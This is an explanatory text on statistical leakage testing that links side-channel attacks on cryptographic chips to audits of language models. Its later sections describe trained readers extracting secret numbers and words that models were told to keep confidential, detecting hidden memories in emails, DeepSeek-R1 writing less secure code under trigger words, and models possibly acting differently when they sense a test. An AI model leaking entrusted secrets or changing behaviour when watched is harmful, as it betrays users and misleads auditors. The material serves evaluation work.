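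If two values are equally likely and have the same noise, the attacker guesses wrong with probability ½ erfc(Δ/(2√2)), where erfc is a standard function for the tails of a bell curve and Δ² = (M₁ − M₂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(M₁ − M₂). With one moment, Δ is Cohen's d. The bit in the earlier smart card example had a d of 0.49, so a guess from one reading would be wrong 40% of the time. With 42 independent readings of the same quality, Δ would be 3.2 and the error rate about 6%. A t-test that examines each moment separately doesn't gain from combining readings.

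Chari and colleagues used 42 moments for each key byte. At first they ignored the covariances, and the templates confused some similar bytes in up to 35% of cases. With covariances, the templates identified the right byte in 99.3% of traces, even though the researchers had chosen ten very similar bytes. They estimated a success rate of about 95% for all 256 values.

An attacker who needs a longer key can keep several candidates for one byte and eliminate the wrong ones later. When the researchers kept every candidate at least 1/403 as probable as the best one, they retained the right byte in 99.8% of traces and kept an average of 1.04 candidates. They then built templates that covered two bytes, using 84 moments. A wrong first byte is easier to spot this way because it changes the calculations that follow. Only one trace in 16,000 still had a wrong first byte among its candidates.

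Choosing the moments remains difficult. *Template Attacks in Principal Subspaces*, by Archambeau, Peeters and colleagues, lists it among the major practical concerns. Using more moments captures more of the leak but requires more estimates, and a template with 42 moments contains 903 variances and covariances. In *Efficient Template Attacks*, Choudary and Kuhn describe numerical obstacles in these calculations. They pool the covariance estimates across all data values, which extracts more information with less computation.

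Chari and colleagues call their attack the strongest possible in an information-theoretic sense. This is true only if the templates describe the device accurately, because perceived information falls when a leakage model is wrong.

### A classifier as a leakage test

A trained classifier can also serve as a leakage test. *DL-LA* (Moos, Wegener and Moradi, 2021) presents a complete neural-network test of this kind, called Deep Learning Leakage Assessment.

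The evaluator records traces for two fixed inputs in random order and trains a network to tell them apart. The network then classifies M new traces, half from each input. If nothing leaks, it can only guess, and the number of correct answers follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in M coin tosses. The p-value for s or more correct answers is

p = 0.5ᴹ Σ C(M, k), for k from s to M

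where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of M. Moos and colleagues report a leak if p is at most 0.00001. Seventeen correct answers out of 17 would be enough, because 0.5¹⁷ is 0.0000076. A less accurate network needs more traces to reach the same threshold:

| Accuracy on new traces | New traces needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 76 |
| 60% | 470 |
| 51% | 45,600 |
| 50.1% | 4,549,000 |

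In a side-channel leakage test, an accuracy of 50.1% can be conclusive, although it would be useless in most applications of machine learning. Masking randomises the values inside a chip, so even a good classifier can't label individual traces reliably.

The number of training traces shows how much data an attacker would need to learn something useful, while the number of new traces determines only how confident the evaluator can be that the network learned something. If the network learned nothing, its accuracy will stay close to 50% however many new traces the evaluator adds.

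A network can combine readings from many moments, and it can cope with traces that don't line up. Moos and colleagues tested this on nine implementations of PRESENT, the small cipher from the chi-squared experiments. The table shows how many traces each method needed in five of them:

| Device | t-test | Chi-squared test | Network, training only | Network, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected FPGA with a randomised clock | 2,000 | 4,900 | 150 | 10,150 |
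| Masked FPGA | 1,100,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Masked FPGA, shares handled one after another | 46,500,000 | over 50,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 25,000,000 |
| Masked custom chip | 8,100,000 | 15,000,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Masked microcontroller | 800 | 3,600 | 500 | 80,500 |

The randomised clock makes each operation happen at a different time in every trace, and a language model's answers are hard to align for a similar reason. In the third and fifth rows, no single moment reveals the data, so the t-test worked only because the researchers used their knowledge of the design to choose which moments to combine. The network received the raw traces.

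The paper's abstract says that the networks outperformed the older tests in every scenario, which is true if we count only the training traces, apart from one tie with the chi-squared test. If we count all the traces the evaluator has to collect, the network needed fewer than the older tests in the hardest cases and more in the easy ones. The researchers found their network designs by trial and error on side-channel data, and they don't claim the networks will beat the older tests on other traces.

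A classifier can also appear to succeed without learning anything about the leak. If 50.4% of the new traces come from one input, a network that always predicts that input will be right 50.4% of the time. With 500,000 new traces, an accuracy of 50.6% has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷ if the two groups are the same size, but about 10⁻³ if one group makes up 50.4%. Moos and colleagues therefore require an exactly even split.

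In some experiments, they trained the network for 30 passes through the data and reported the best result. Picking the best of 30 results raises the false positive rate, but only to at most 0.03% at their threshold of 0.00001. The same practice would be a serious problem at a threshold of 5%. As a check, they trained networks on random data with random labels and never saw a p-value below 0.01.

Training also has a random element. *Beyond TVLA* repeated it ten times on the same traces, and some runs missed the leak when they stopped before 20 passes. The paper recommends at least 50. For the first masked FPGA, the analysis took 51 minutes with a graphics card, compared with about 90 seconds for the t-test, and the paper mentions this extra effort as a drawback.

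To locate a leak, the evaluator calculates how much a small change in each reading would alter the network's output. This may miss some leaks, because when two moments carry the same information, the network may use just one of them. The designer may then find another leak after repairing the first.

### Secret numbers in harmless answers

A template attack requires the attacker to practise on an identical device. This is easy with a commercial language model, because anyone can query the same model with secrets they choose. Fairoze and colleagues trained readers this way for each of their eight models, which had to keep one number secret while doing tasks that called for other numbers.

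In their standard design, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets for each model and secret length, and collected 10 answers for every combination of secret and task. They used 80% of the secrets for training and 10% for tuning, and scored the readers on the remaining 10%. Most of the readers were small language models fine-tuned to estimate the probability of each digit.

They measured success by the share of correct guesses and by channel entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the reader has seen the answers:

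channel entropy = sum over all digits of the average of −log₂ P_reader(true digit)

A reader that gives every digit a probability of 10% leaves 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for a two-digit secret. A reader that is always certain and right leaves none. These are the best results for two-digit secrets:

| Model | Digits recovered | Bits left, out of 6.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 |
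| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 |

The two measures can disagree because a guess can be correct even when the reader is unsure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 2.06 bits correspond to a typical probability of about 49% for each true digit, which is enough to make it the top guess.

For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the trained readers were left with 6.52 and 6.62 bits of uncertainty about the secret, almost as much as a reader that learned nothing. With secrets of four or more digits, no reader beat chance on either model. Larger training sets didn't help with two-digit secrets, so too little data probably wasn't the cause of the failure. A different kind of reader might still succeed.

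The 82% success rate for recovering four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a much larger, adaptive design. The researchers used 50,000 secrets and based each request on the digits already recovered. Collecting the 200,000 answers would cost about $5,000 at list prices. With the standard tasks, the success rate was 44% for both Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's rate was only 23% with the adaptive tasks.

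As a control, Fairoze and colleagues trained identical readers on shuffled secrets. These readers beat chance by at most 2 percentage points, so the training procedure itself didn't produce the results.

The readers seem to exploit the models' attempts to hide the secret. A model that lists random two-digit numbers should include any particular number about 1% of the time. If it has to keep 42 private, it may leave 42 out, and a reader can infer the secret from its absence. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more strongly also leaked more (a rank correlation of 0.95). This mostly reflects the difference between the models that leak and those that don't. Among three leaky models, the correlation was 0.50, which is indistinguishable from zero.

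Two further experiments support this explanation. One placed other numbers of the same length in the prompt, and the readers recovered only the protected one. The other varied how forcefully the instructions demanded secrecy. For Opus, a reader recovered 64% of digits under a long, formal confidentiality policy but only 5% under a one-line request. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked regardless of the wording. Its reader recovered 66% of digits even when the secret was one line in a file of personal data with a general instruction to keep everything confidential. This is an exception to the paper's statement that readers recover nothing under such general instructions.

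The leak extends beyond the numbers in an answer. The researchers collected answers to 178 requests from real users, with a one-digit secret in the prompt, and deleted every digit from the answers. A reader identified Opus's secret from embeddings of the remaining text in 61% of 80 held-out trials, against 10% by chance. Digit counts from the original text had given only 16%. For GPT-5.4, features based on answer length gave 41%. None of the 42 controls with shuffled labels was significant.

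### Best cases and repeated values

The headline figures are best cases. When researchers pick the highest of many scores on the same test secrets, that score is partly luck. When they instead averaged the results of a single type of reader over three random splits of the data, 4.2 bits of Claude Opus 4.6's two-digit secret remained unrecovered, compared with 2.06 in the best case. The figures also depend on the choice of task. Open-ended and conversational tasks showed no detectable leakage of two-digit secrets for any model.

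Another problem is that the training and test sets share secrets. The researchers split the 1,000 secrets by draw, and the same number can be drawn more than once. With one-digit secrets, all ten values appeared in both sets. With two-digit secrets, all 63 different values in the test set also appeared in training. A reader could therefore learn what answers look like when the secret is 42 without learning anything that would help with an unfamiliar number.

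The evidence of dependence still holds, because the test answers were new, and if they had nothing to do with the secret, having seen 42 before would not help the reader. Testing on secrets the reader has already seen is also realistic, since an attacker can try all 100 two-digit numbers beforehand. But the scores don't measure how well a reader would do when there are too many possible secrets to list.

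Fairoze and colleagues also tested readers on two-digit numbers that were missing from the training data:

| Model | Digits recovered, best case, familiar values | Digits recovered, unfamiliar values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 11.3% |

Chance is 10%, so the reader for Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned almost nothing that carried over to new numbers. The columns are not strictly comparable, because the second doesn't select the best reader and task. The second column also uses only ten secrets per model. In a related experiment, the researchers repeated the test with five different choices of the ten secrets. The share of whole secrets recovered from Opus averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

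Repetition is a much smaller problem with longer secrets. In the standard four-digit design, only 5 of the 98 test values also occurred in training. The adaptive design kept training and test values separate, so familiar numbers can't explain the 82%. That result still depends on favourable conditions. Another experiment with four-digit secrets added other numbers to the prompt and did not adapt the requests. The readers recovered the whole secret from Opus or Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 0.3% to 2.3% of cases. These rates are at least 30 times the 0.01% expected by chance, so they are strong evidence of dependence, but an attacker would seldom learn the number.

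### Memories that the text does not mention

Chatbots can store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. Fairoze and colleagues asked whether a reader could tell which stored memories Claude Opus 4.6 had in its prompt when it wrote an ordinary text, such as an email. They used 15 memories from one user profile and gave the model a random subset each time.

One experiment compared a fine-tuned reader with a text-only judge, a language model that looked only for explicit mentions of a memory. Each was scored by its advantage, the share of included memories it flagged minus the share of absent memories it flagged. Random guessing gives an advantage of zero. The fine-tuned reader's advantage was 0.319, and the text-only judge's was 0.058.

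In one email, Opus explained to a review committee why its user's productivity had changed. The email mentioned four days of leave for a court case, and both readers detected the memory of that leave. The prompt also contained a memory about two books on adoption. The trained reader detected this memory too, although the email never mentioned the books.

This experiment is closer to a test for hidden conditioning than the number experiments are, because it checks whether context influenced a text that did not need it. However, the result is much weaker evidence about any single email. The trained reader flagged 63.8% of the memories that were present, but its advantage of 0.319 means it also flagged 31.9% of those that were absent. At a stricter setting that matched the judge's false positive rate of 2.4%, the reader found 14.0% of the included memories, while the judge found 8.2%. Some memories,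 such as the court case, were relevant to the task, so their influence may be legitimate.

### A reader without training

The experiments in *Can You Keep a Secret?* need no training data. A language model reads two stories written with different secret words and picks the one written with a given word. By default, the same model writes and reads the stories.

Each comparison appears in both orders because some readers favour one position. In one order alone, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time. Showing both orders cancels this bias, since a reader that always picks the first story is right exactly half the time.

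The researchers varied the instructions and the task. In one version, they told the writer not to mention the word or hint at it. In another, they told it to avoid any theme or image that anyone could associate with the word. They also asked for short jokes instead of stories. The table shows how often the reader chose correctly:

| Writer and reader | Story, told not to reveal the word | Story, told to avoid all associations | Short joke, told not to reveal the word |
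|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 50.0% |

A score depends on the reader as well as the writer. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 86.7% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did with its own stories. DeepSeek matched Opus's stories 66.7% of the time. A better reader may therefore find leakage even when another reader finds none.

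The short jokes revealed little about the secret word because the models repeated the same ones. Opus wrote a joke about scientists not trusting atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and a joke about a library for the other four. The researchers conclude that short jokes leak nothing, which is fair as a claim about which word the prompt contained.

But Opus told the library joke all 15 times when there was no secret. The atom joke appeared 11 times out of 15 with a secret and never without one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.00005 for this difference. The jokes clearly depended on which kind of prompt Opus received. We can't attribute this to the secret alone, because only the prompt without a secret described the model as a creative writer. Testing whether the prompt affected the joke would give a different answer from testing whether the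 joke revealed the word.

### Why scores below chance are also evidence

If a story has nothing to do with the secret word, any reader can expect to be right half the time. A score far below 50% is therefore as informative as one far above it. When GPT-5.4 had to avoid all associations, the reader was wrong 91.2% of the time, so reversing its answers would make it right that often.

The reader looks for the story that resembles the secret word, but the writer has made its story as unlike that word as it can. When the secret word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. A story written to avoid a different word is likely to fit "patience" better, so the reader picks that one.

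Telling readers to look for conspicuous absences raised Opus's score from 25.0% to 59.5% and Grok 4's from 30.3% to 69.8%. Most other readers still scored below 50%.

Sometimes the avoidance is visible only across several stories. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to avoid all associations with its word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. The story that had to avoid "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. No one could identify the secret word from that story alone, but someone who had read the others could work it out by elimination.

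An evaluator must decide before seeing the results whether scores below chance will count as evidence of dependence. *Can You Keep a Secret?* uses a two-sided binomial test, which counts scores both above and below chance. *Deep Learning Leakage Assessment* counts only high scores, which is reasonable because its network learns from labelled traces which way the difference runs. An untrained reader may assume the wrong direction and so score below chance even when there is a dependence.

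Low scores can also arise by chance. Fairoze and colleagues' reader recovered only 4% to 6% of GPT-5.4 nano's digits in the tests with unfamiliar numbers, less than the 10% expected from guessing. But those tests covered ten two-digit secrets, or 20 digits in total. A reader that ignored the text and always gave the same answer would score 5% if that answer matched just one of those 20 digits.

### How much evidence 420 decisions provide

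The story scores in *Can You Keep a Secret?* come from about 420 decisions per model, but those decisions involve only about 15 stories, one for each secret word. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs, and the reader saw each pair four times, once for each combination of target word and order.

The paper's binomial test treats the 420 decisions as independent coin tosses. On that assumption, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's score of 41.9% is more than three standard errors below 50%. But each story takes part in 56 decisions, and each word is the target in 28. If a story suits its word badly, the reader will make the same mistake repeatedly. The reader of GPT-5.4's stories was right every time for "entropy" and 86% of the time for "justice", but 4% of the time for "copper" and never for "bracket".

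Suppose the stories had nothing to do with the words and the reader always chose the story that better suited the target word. The score for "copper" would then depend on how well its story happened to suit "copper" compared with the other 14 stories. Every rank would be equally likely, so the score could be anything from 0% to 100%. The average of 15 such scores would have a standard error of about 8 points, more than three times the binomial figure.

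Several results remain convincing by this stricter standard. Llama 4's 79.3% is about 3.6 standard errors above chance, and Sonnet's 70.5% is about 2.5 above. GPT-5.4's 8.8% under the instruction to avoid associations is 5 standard errors below chance. But Grok 4's 63.9% is less than 2 standard errors from chance, and GPT-5.4's 41.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 44.6% are within about one. The researchers interpret the last two scores as reversed leakage, but on these stories alone they could be due to chance.

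Repeating the experiment with new words provides more independent evidence than asking further questions about the same stories. The researchers repeated it with 15 nouns drawn randomly from a list of common words and with 15 words that each model chose for itself. GPT-5.4 scored 41.0% and 32.6%, bringing its average over all three sets to 38.5%, about 2.4 standard errors below chance, which makes a real reversal more plausible. The four highest-scoring models stayed above 50% with both new sets, but scored only 60.0% to 69.5% with the random nouns. Words such as "lighthouse" and "violin" probably leave clearer traces in a story than words such as "panel" or "processing".

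The researchers also asked readers to name the secret word, with up to 20 guesses. They succeeded in 45 of 210 trials across the seven models, including 14 of 30 for Opus. A chance match is far less likely here than in a choice between two stories. In the five main models' control stories, which had no secret, a reader named the word by accident only once.

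## How many samples are needed, and what a negative result is worth

A t-test may stay below its threshold because the device doesn't leak, or because the evaluator collected too few traces. Likewise, a trained reader may fail to recover a secret because the answers contain no information about it, or because the reader had too few examples to learn from. To judge a negative result, an evaluator has to know the smallest dependence the test would probably have detected. It is best to work this out before collecting data, since the same calculation gives the number of samples needed.

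### The sample-size formula

For a t-test on two groups of equal size and similar variance, Whitnall and Oswald give the total number of traces as

N = 4[z(α/2) + z(β)]² / d²

Here α is the false positive rate the evaluator accepts, β is the probability of missing a real difference (so the power is 1 − β), and d is Cohen's d. z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. If α and β are both 5%, z(α/2) is 1.96 and z(β) is 1.645.

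With N/2 traces in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 2/√N standard deviations, so a true difference of d standard deviations equals d√N/2 standard errors. The measured difference must reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, but it varies between experiments. For 95% of experiments to reach that threshold, the true difference must be 1.645 standard errors above it, or 3.605 in total. Setting d√N/2 equal to 3.605 and solving for N gives N ≈ 52/d².

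For an effect of 0.04, N is 4 × 3.605² / 0.04², or 32,487 traces. Halving the effect quadruples N. N is much less sensitive to the error rates. Lowering both from 5% to 0.001%, a factor of 5,000, raises it only from 32,487 to 188,446.

Choosing d is the hard part. Whitnall and Oswald recommend taking it from earlier experiments on similar devices or, ideally, from a judgement about how large an effect must be to matter. Evaluators should not take it from the data they are testing, because the power to detect the observed effect only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 5% has an "observed power" of about 50%, whatever the sample size.

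### What the chip standard could detect

The 2016 edition of ISO 17825 fixed the number of traces without reference to any effect size. It required 10,000 for security level 3 and 100,000 for level 4, the two highest levels for cryptographic modules. Whitnall and Oswald calculated what these samples could detect at a single moment in the trace, with a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
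|---|---|---|
| Traces | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Time allowed for each test | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Smallest effect detected 95% of the time | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Chance of detecting an effect of 0.04 | 52% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 | 7% | 35% |
| Chance of detecting an effect of 0.001 | 2.8% | 3.6% |

The last row shows almost no detection. The calculation counts only results in the right direction, and a device with no leak would produce such a result 2.5% of the time.

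The standard did not make clear whether the 10,000 traces were for each group or for both together. The table treats them as the total. If each group had 10,000, the smallest effect reliably detected at level 3 would fall from 0.072 to 0.051. The threshold is also uncertain. Saarinen's *Applicability of ISO Standard Side-Channel Leakage Tests to NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives it as a t of 4.5, which is far stricter than a 5% significance level. At about that strictness, Whitnall and Oswald's figures for the smallest reliably detected effect become 0.12 for level 3 and 0.04 for level 4.

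To find out which effects matter in practice, they needed a criterion other than the t-test itself, because picking out the effects that a t-test flags and then asking how large they are would be circular. They chose successful attacks. They attacked three devices running AES, using up to 10,000 traces for each, and kept only the moments at which the attack ranked the right key value first, both with the full set of traces and with 99% of it. They then measured the effect at each of those moments:

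| Device | Smallest exploitable effect | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM-M0 processor | 0.044 | 0.116 | 0.909 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 0.041 | 0.167 | 1.427 |
| RFID chip | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.394 |

A level 3 test would therefore often miss the weakest leaks that an attacker could exploit on these devices. An attacker with more than 10,000 traces could probably exploit even weaker leaks. Other researchers have broken masked hardware using up to 500 million traces, which led Whitnall and Oswald to propose a category of "tiny" effects, with a d of 0.001. Detecting a tiny effect with 5% error rates takes nearly 52 million traces. The FPGA boards in the 2011 TVLA tests produced 20 traces per second, so they would take 27 minutes to collect 32,487 traces and 30 days to collect 52 million.

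A device often leaks at several moments, which helps the evaluator because detecting one leak is enough to fail the device. The ARM processor had about 30 exploitable moments in a trace of 1,400 readings. If all 30 had an effect of 0.04 and the tests were independent, a level 3 test would have a 52% chance of detecting any particular leak and would almost certainly detect at least one. Requiring two separate experiments to agree lowers the chance to 9% for a particular leak and 93% for at least one, because each experiment gets only half the traces and both must detect the leak. An auditor who reduces each of a model's answers to one score makes only one comparison, so doesn't benefit from having many chances to detect a leak.

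### The 2024 edition

The second edition of ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) replaced the first. Its foreword lists three main changes: updated test methods, numbered requirements, and a new introduction on how much security users should expect when a module passes.

Saarinen describes a 2021 working draft that changed how sample sizes are set. The draft assigns each security level an effect size, 0.04 for level 3 and 0.01 for level 4, and the laboratory calculates the number of traces and the threshold from that effect size and the two error rates. The 2016 approach set the number of traces first, which determined the effect that could be detected. With 5% error rates and a single comparison, the draft's calculation gives 32,487 traces for level 3 and about 520,000 for level 4. The draft also corrects for testing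 many moments at once, which raises both numbers. The published edition may differ from the draft.

In the new introduction, ISO/IEC describes the assurance the method provides as low to medium, and rules out a high level because the laboratory tests the device as a closed box. It also warns that even if a device passes the test for a kind of attack, attackers with more resources may succeed with it.

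### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Many properties of a model's output are yes-or-no: a program is secure or insecure, an agent allows an action or blocks it. For these the evaluator compares two rates, p₁ and p₂, instead of two averages. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), and substituting this into the t-test formula gives the textbook sample size for each group:

n = [z(α/2) + z(β)]² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

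CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1 provides realistic rates. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten security categories and combined them with 121 versions of the system prompt. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a customer or a place unrelated to the tasks, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers ran the openly available model themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. They sent every combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers, or 250 for each version of the system prompt. A second language model graded each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

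To detect the difference between the 19% rate of vulnerable code without trigger words and the 27.2% rate for the industrial control system in Tibet, a new experiment with 5% error rates needs about 680 answers to each version of the prompt. Smaller differences require many more:

| Rate with the trigger (19% without it) | Answers per version, 80% power | Answers per version, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
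| 27.2% | 410 | 680 |
| 23.1% | 1,550 | 2,560 |
| 21% | 6,280 | 10,400 |
| 20% | 24,600 | 40,800 |

Anyone who repeats the study should plan for a difference smaller than 8.2 points. The Tibet prompt was one of 120 additions, and a result that stands out among so many is probably partly due to luck. If the true difference is half as large, the new study needs nearly four times as many answers to detect it.

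CrowdStrike doesn't state how many answers the 19% is based on. If that number was also 250, the difference has a standard error of 3.8 points and a p-value of about 3%, without correcting for the number of prompts tried. A test of that size detects a true difference of 8.2 points only about 59% of the time. A trigger would have to raise the rate from 19% to about 33% for the test to detect it 95% of the time. Some of the additions that had no statistically significant effect may therefore have raised the rate by several points.

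Grading errors also make differences harder to detect. The grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers checked by a human annotator. If it misjudges 9% of vulnerable answers and 9% of non-vulnerable ones, regardless of the prompt, true rates of 12.2% and 22.2% become measured rates of 19% and 27.2%, and the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.2. Detecting it would then take about 680 answers per version, compared with about 360 for a perfect grader.

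Refusals reduce the sample further. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, so 250 requests would yield about 140 programs. The tasks it refused may also have been harder or easier than those it accepted, in which case the two rates describe different mixes of tasks.

In a follow-up experiment, CrowdStrike asked the model for a complete web application, with several triggers in the prompt, including a mention of Uyghurs. It reports that every attempt had severe flaws and that 35% stored passwords with insecure protection or none. Versions for a football fan club had milder flaws. The page doesn't give the number of attempts or a rate for the fan club versions, so these results can't go into the formula.

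CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official Chinese positions may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things generally, and that this association affected its code. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

### Why more answers don't replace more prompts

The two-proportion formula assumes that the answers are independent. Five answers to the same programming task are not independent evidence about programming tasks in general, because a trigger may affect some tasks more than others. The same problem affected the study of secret words in stories, where 420 decisions concerned only about 15 stories.

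Suppose an auditor tests k tasks, with m answers per task under each of two prompts. The difference between the two rates then has a standard error of

√(τ²/k + w/(km))

where τ is the standard deviation of the trigger's effect from task to task, and w is the variance due to random sampling of answers. More answers per task increase m and shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

For example, the rate of vulnerable code might be 19% for every task without the trigger, and the trigger might raise it to 60% for one task in five while leaving the others unchanged. The average with the trigger is then 27.2%, as in CrowdStrike's result. The auditor can spend 250 answers per prompt in different ways:

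| Tasks | Answers per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 5 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 25 | 6.3 points |
| 1 | 250 | 16.8 points |

With ten tasks, even unlimited answers per task would leave a standard error of 5.2 points, which is larger than the error from CrowdStrike's 50 tasks with five answers each. With a single task, the auditor would most likely pick one that the trigger doesn't affect and find nothing. CrowdStrike's design is a reasonable compromise in this example. Model Equality Testing also spread its answers across prompts, using 25.

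Repeated answers are still useful. If the claim concerns only one prompt, the first term disappears, and more answers reduce the error as far as the auditor likes. An auditor also needs repeated answers to each task to learn which tasks the trigger affects. In the example, an auditor who collected ten more answers to an affected task would learn a lot about that task but very little about the other 49.

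### Certifying vulnerability and certifying security

Whitnall and Oswald distinguish between certifying vulnerability, which requires a laboratory to find a leak at one or more moments, and certifying security, which requires it to find no leak after testing thoroughly. The main danger is a false positive in the first case and a missed leak in the second. They conclude that the level 4 sample size is adequate for certifying security against effects of about 0.04, but that the 2016 edition as a whole can't reliably certify vulnerability because it produces too many false positives.

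Audits of language models have the same asymmetry. An auditor can refute non-interference with one prompt and one pair of names, if they collect enough answers to rule out chance, but no number of passed prompts can establish it.

A negative result can still set a limit on the size of an effect. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/n, a textbook approximation for 95% confidence. Fairoze and colleagues asked models for their secret number 160 times without a single disclosure, which is compatible with an average disclosure rate across those models of up to about 1.9%. This limit applies only to requests like theirs, not to the harmless tasks from which their readers recovered the numbers.

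For this reason Whitnall and Oswald ask evaluators to report the error rates, the smallest effect the test could detect and the limits of what it covered, along with the verdict. "No leak found" means little by itself, but a customer can compare devices if the report says "no leak found at this moment by a test that detects effects of 0.04 in 95% of cases".

They also suggest testing in two stages. An exploratory stage would show where leaks are likely, what form they take and how the readings depend on each other. The laboratory would use these results to plan a second stage with fewer tests and enough fresh traces for each. They leave the details to later work.

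### Coverage

A powerful test can miss a leak if the laboratory never looks in the right place. Whitnall and Oswald borrow the notion of coverage from software testing, where engineers measure what share of a program's lines, functions or branches their tests have run. For a leakage test, they ask whether the laboratory has examined:

- every intermediate value that the device computes
- every form the leak could take, including changes in the spread of the readings
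- every moment in the trace, and every combination of moments if a leak could be split between them
- enough of the possible inputs
- every kind of side channel, including timing, temperature, light and sound

No laboratory can do all of this. AES-128 has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of key and input, so any test covers a minute fraction of them and assumes that the rest behave similarly. The 2016 edition covered little even by practical standards. It used one fixed key, one fixed input in the fixed-versus-random test and a small number of intermediate values, and it compared only averages, one moment at a time. The 2024 edition also concentrates on leaks visible at one moment, and ISO/IEC adds that the procedure doesn't test for emissions while a key travels between parts of a chip. Collecting more traces makes the tests more powerful but doesn't widen what they cover, and ISO/IEC says that beyond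 a certain number of traces the level of assurance hardly increases.

A negative result for text also covers only the inputs and output properties that were tested. CrowdStrike tested 50 tasks and 121 system prompts, and measured one property of the output, code security. If every comparison had come out negative, DeepSeek-R1 might still have written less secure code when the sensitive words appeared in the user's message, or in tasks outside the ten categories. It might also have written equally secure code that was slower or harder to maintain. An auditor who compares average sentiment for two names covers even less.

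A model may also behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested, which would make a pass weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

### From a t value to a successful attack

The t-test and chi-squared test indicate whether leakage is present but not whether anyone can exploit it (des Noes, 2024). The t value can't measure how serious a leak is, because it grows with the square root of the number of traces. A t of 10 corresponds to an effect of 0.2 with 10,000 traces, but only 0.02 with a million.

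Dividing out the number of traces gives a more useful quantity, the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance in the readings caused by the data divided by the variance caused by everything else. When a test sorts traces into two equal groups by a single bit, this ratio is approximately t²/N. The smart card in Kocher and colleagues' example had a t of about 15.5 with 4,000 traces, so its ratio was about 0.06.

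Basu Roy, Bhasin and colleagues, in *CC meets FIPS*, use the signal-to-noise ratio to predict how often an attack will succeed. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Run a specific test, which sorts the traces by an intermediate value that depends on the key.
2. Convert the resulting t value to a signal-to-noise ratio.
3. Put that ratio into an existing formula for the attack's success rate, together with the number of traces the attacker has and a measure of how easily the attack confuses the right key with each wrong one.

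The evaluator can estimate the success rate without carrying out the attack hundreds of times. The researchers report that predicted success rates closely matched actual ones on public traces from an AES implementation that leaked by accident.

The method doesn't work with the fixed-versus-random test, where t also depends on the choice of fixed input and can be close to zero even if the device leaks strongly. The prediction also needs a leakage model, such as the assumption that power rises with the number of 1s in the data. If the model is only roughly right, its error acts as extra noise that the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't include, and the predicted success rate will be inaccurate. The estimate also applies to only one kind of attack on one intermediate value, so another attack may succeed more often.

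Whitnall and Oswald argue that an attack should generally need fewer traces than a leakage test, even though recovering a key seems harder than noticing a dependence. An attacker targets one weakness with a tool made for it, while a leakage test has to cover every weakness at once. They conclude that the number of traces a test needs to find a leak should never be used to measure how well the device resists attack.

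A leakage test can find nothing in far more measurements than an attack needs. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published a version of AES protected by two kinds of masking and by shuffling, which randomises the order of operations. *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, by Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues, reports that preliminary TVLA-style tests found no dependence in up to 100,000 measurements. Olivier Bronchain and François-Xavier Standaert then attacked the same software. With fewer than 2,000 measurements, they narrowed the 2¹²⁸ possible keys to under 2³², few enough for a computer to try them all.

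The attackers had advantages that the leakage test did not use. They had read the source code, which is public, and in a learning phase they knew the key and the random numbers behind the masking and shuffling. This let them build templates for each protection separately, undo most of the protections one at a time, and combine evidence from many points in time. The figure of fewer than 2,000 measurements excludes the learning phase. Without the source code or the random numbers, the attack becomes much harder.

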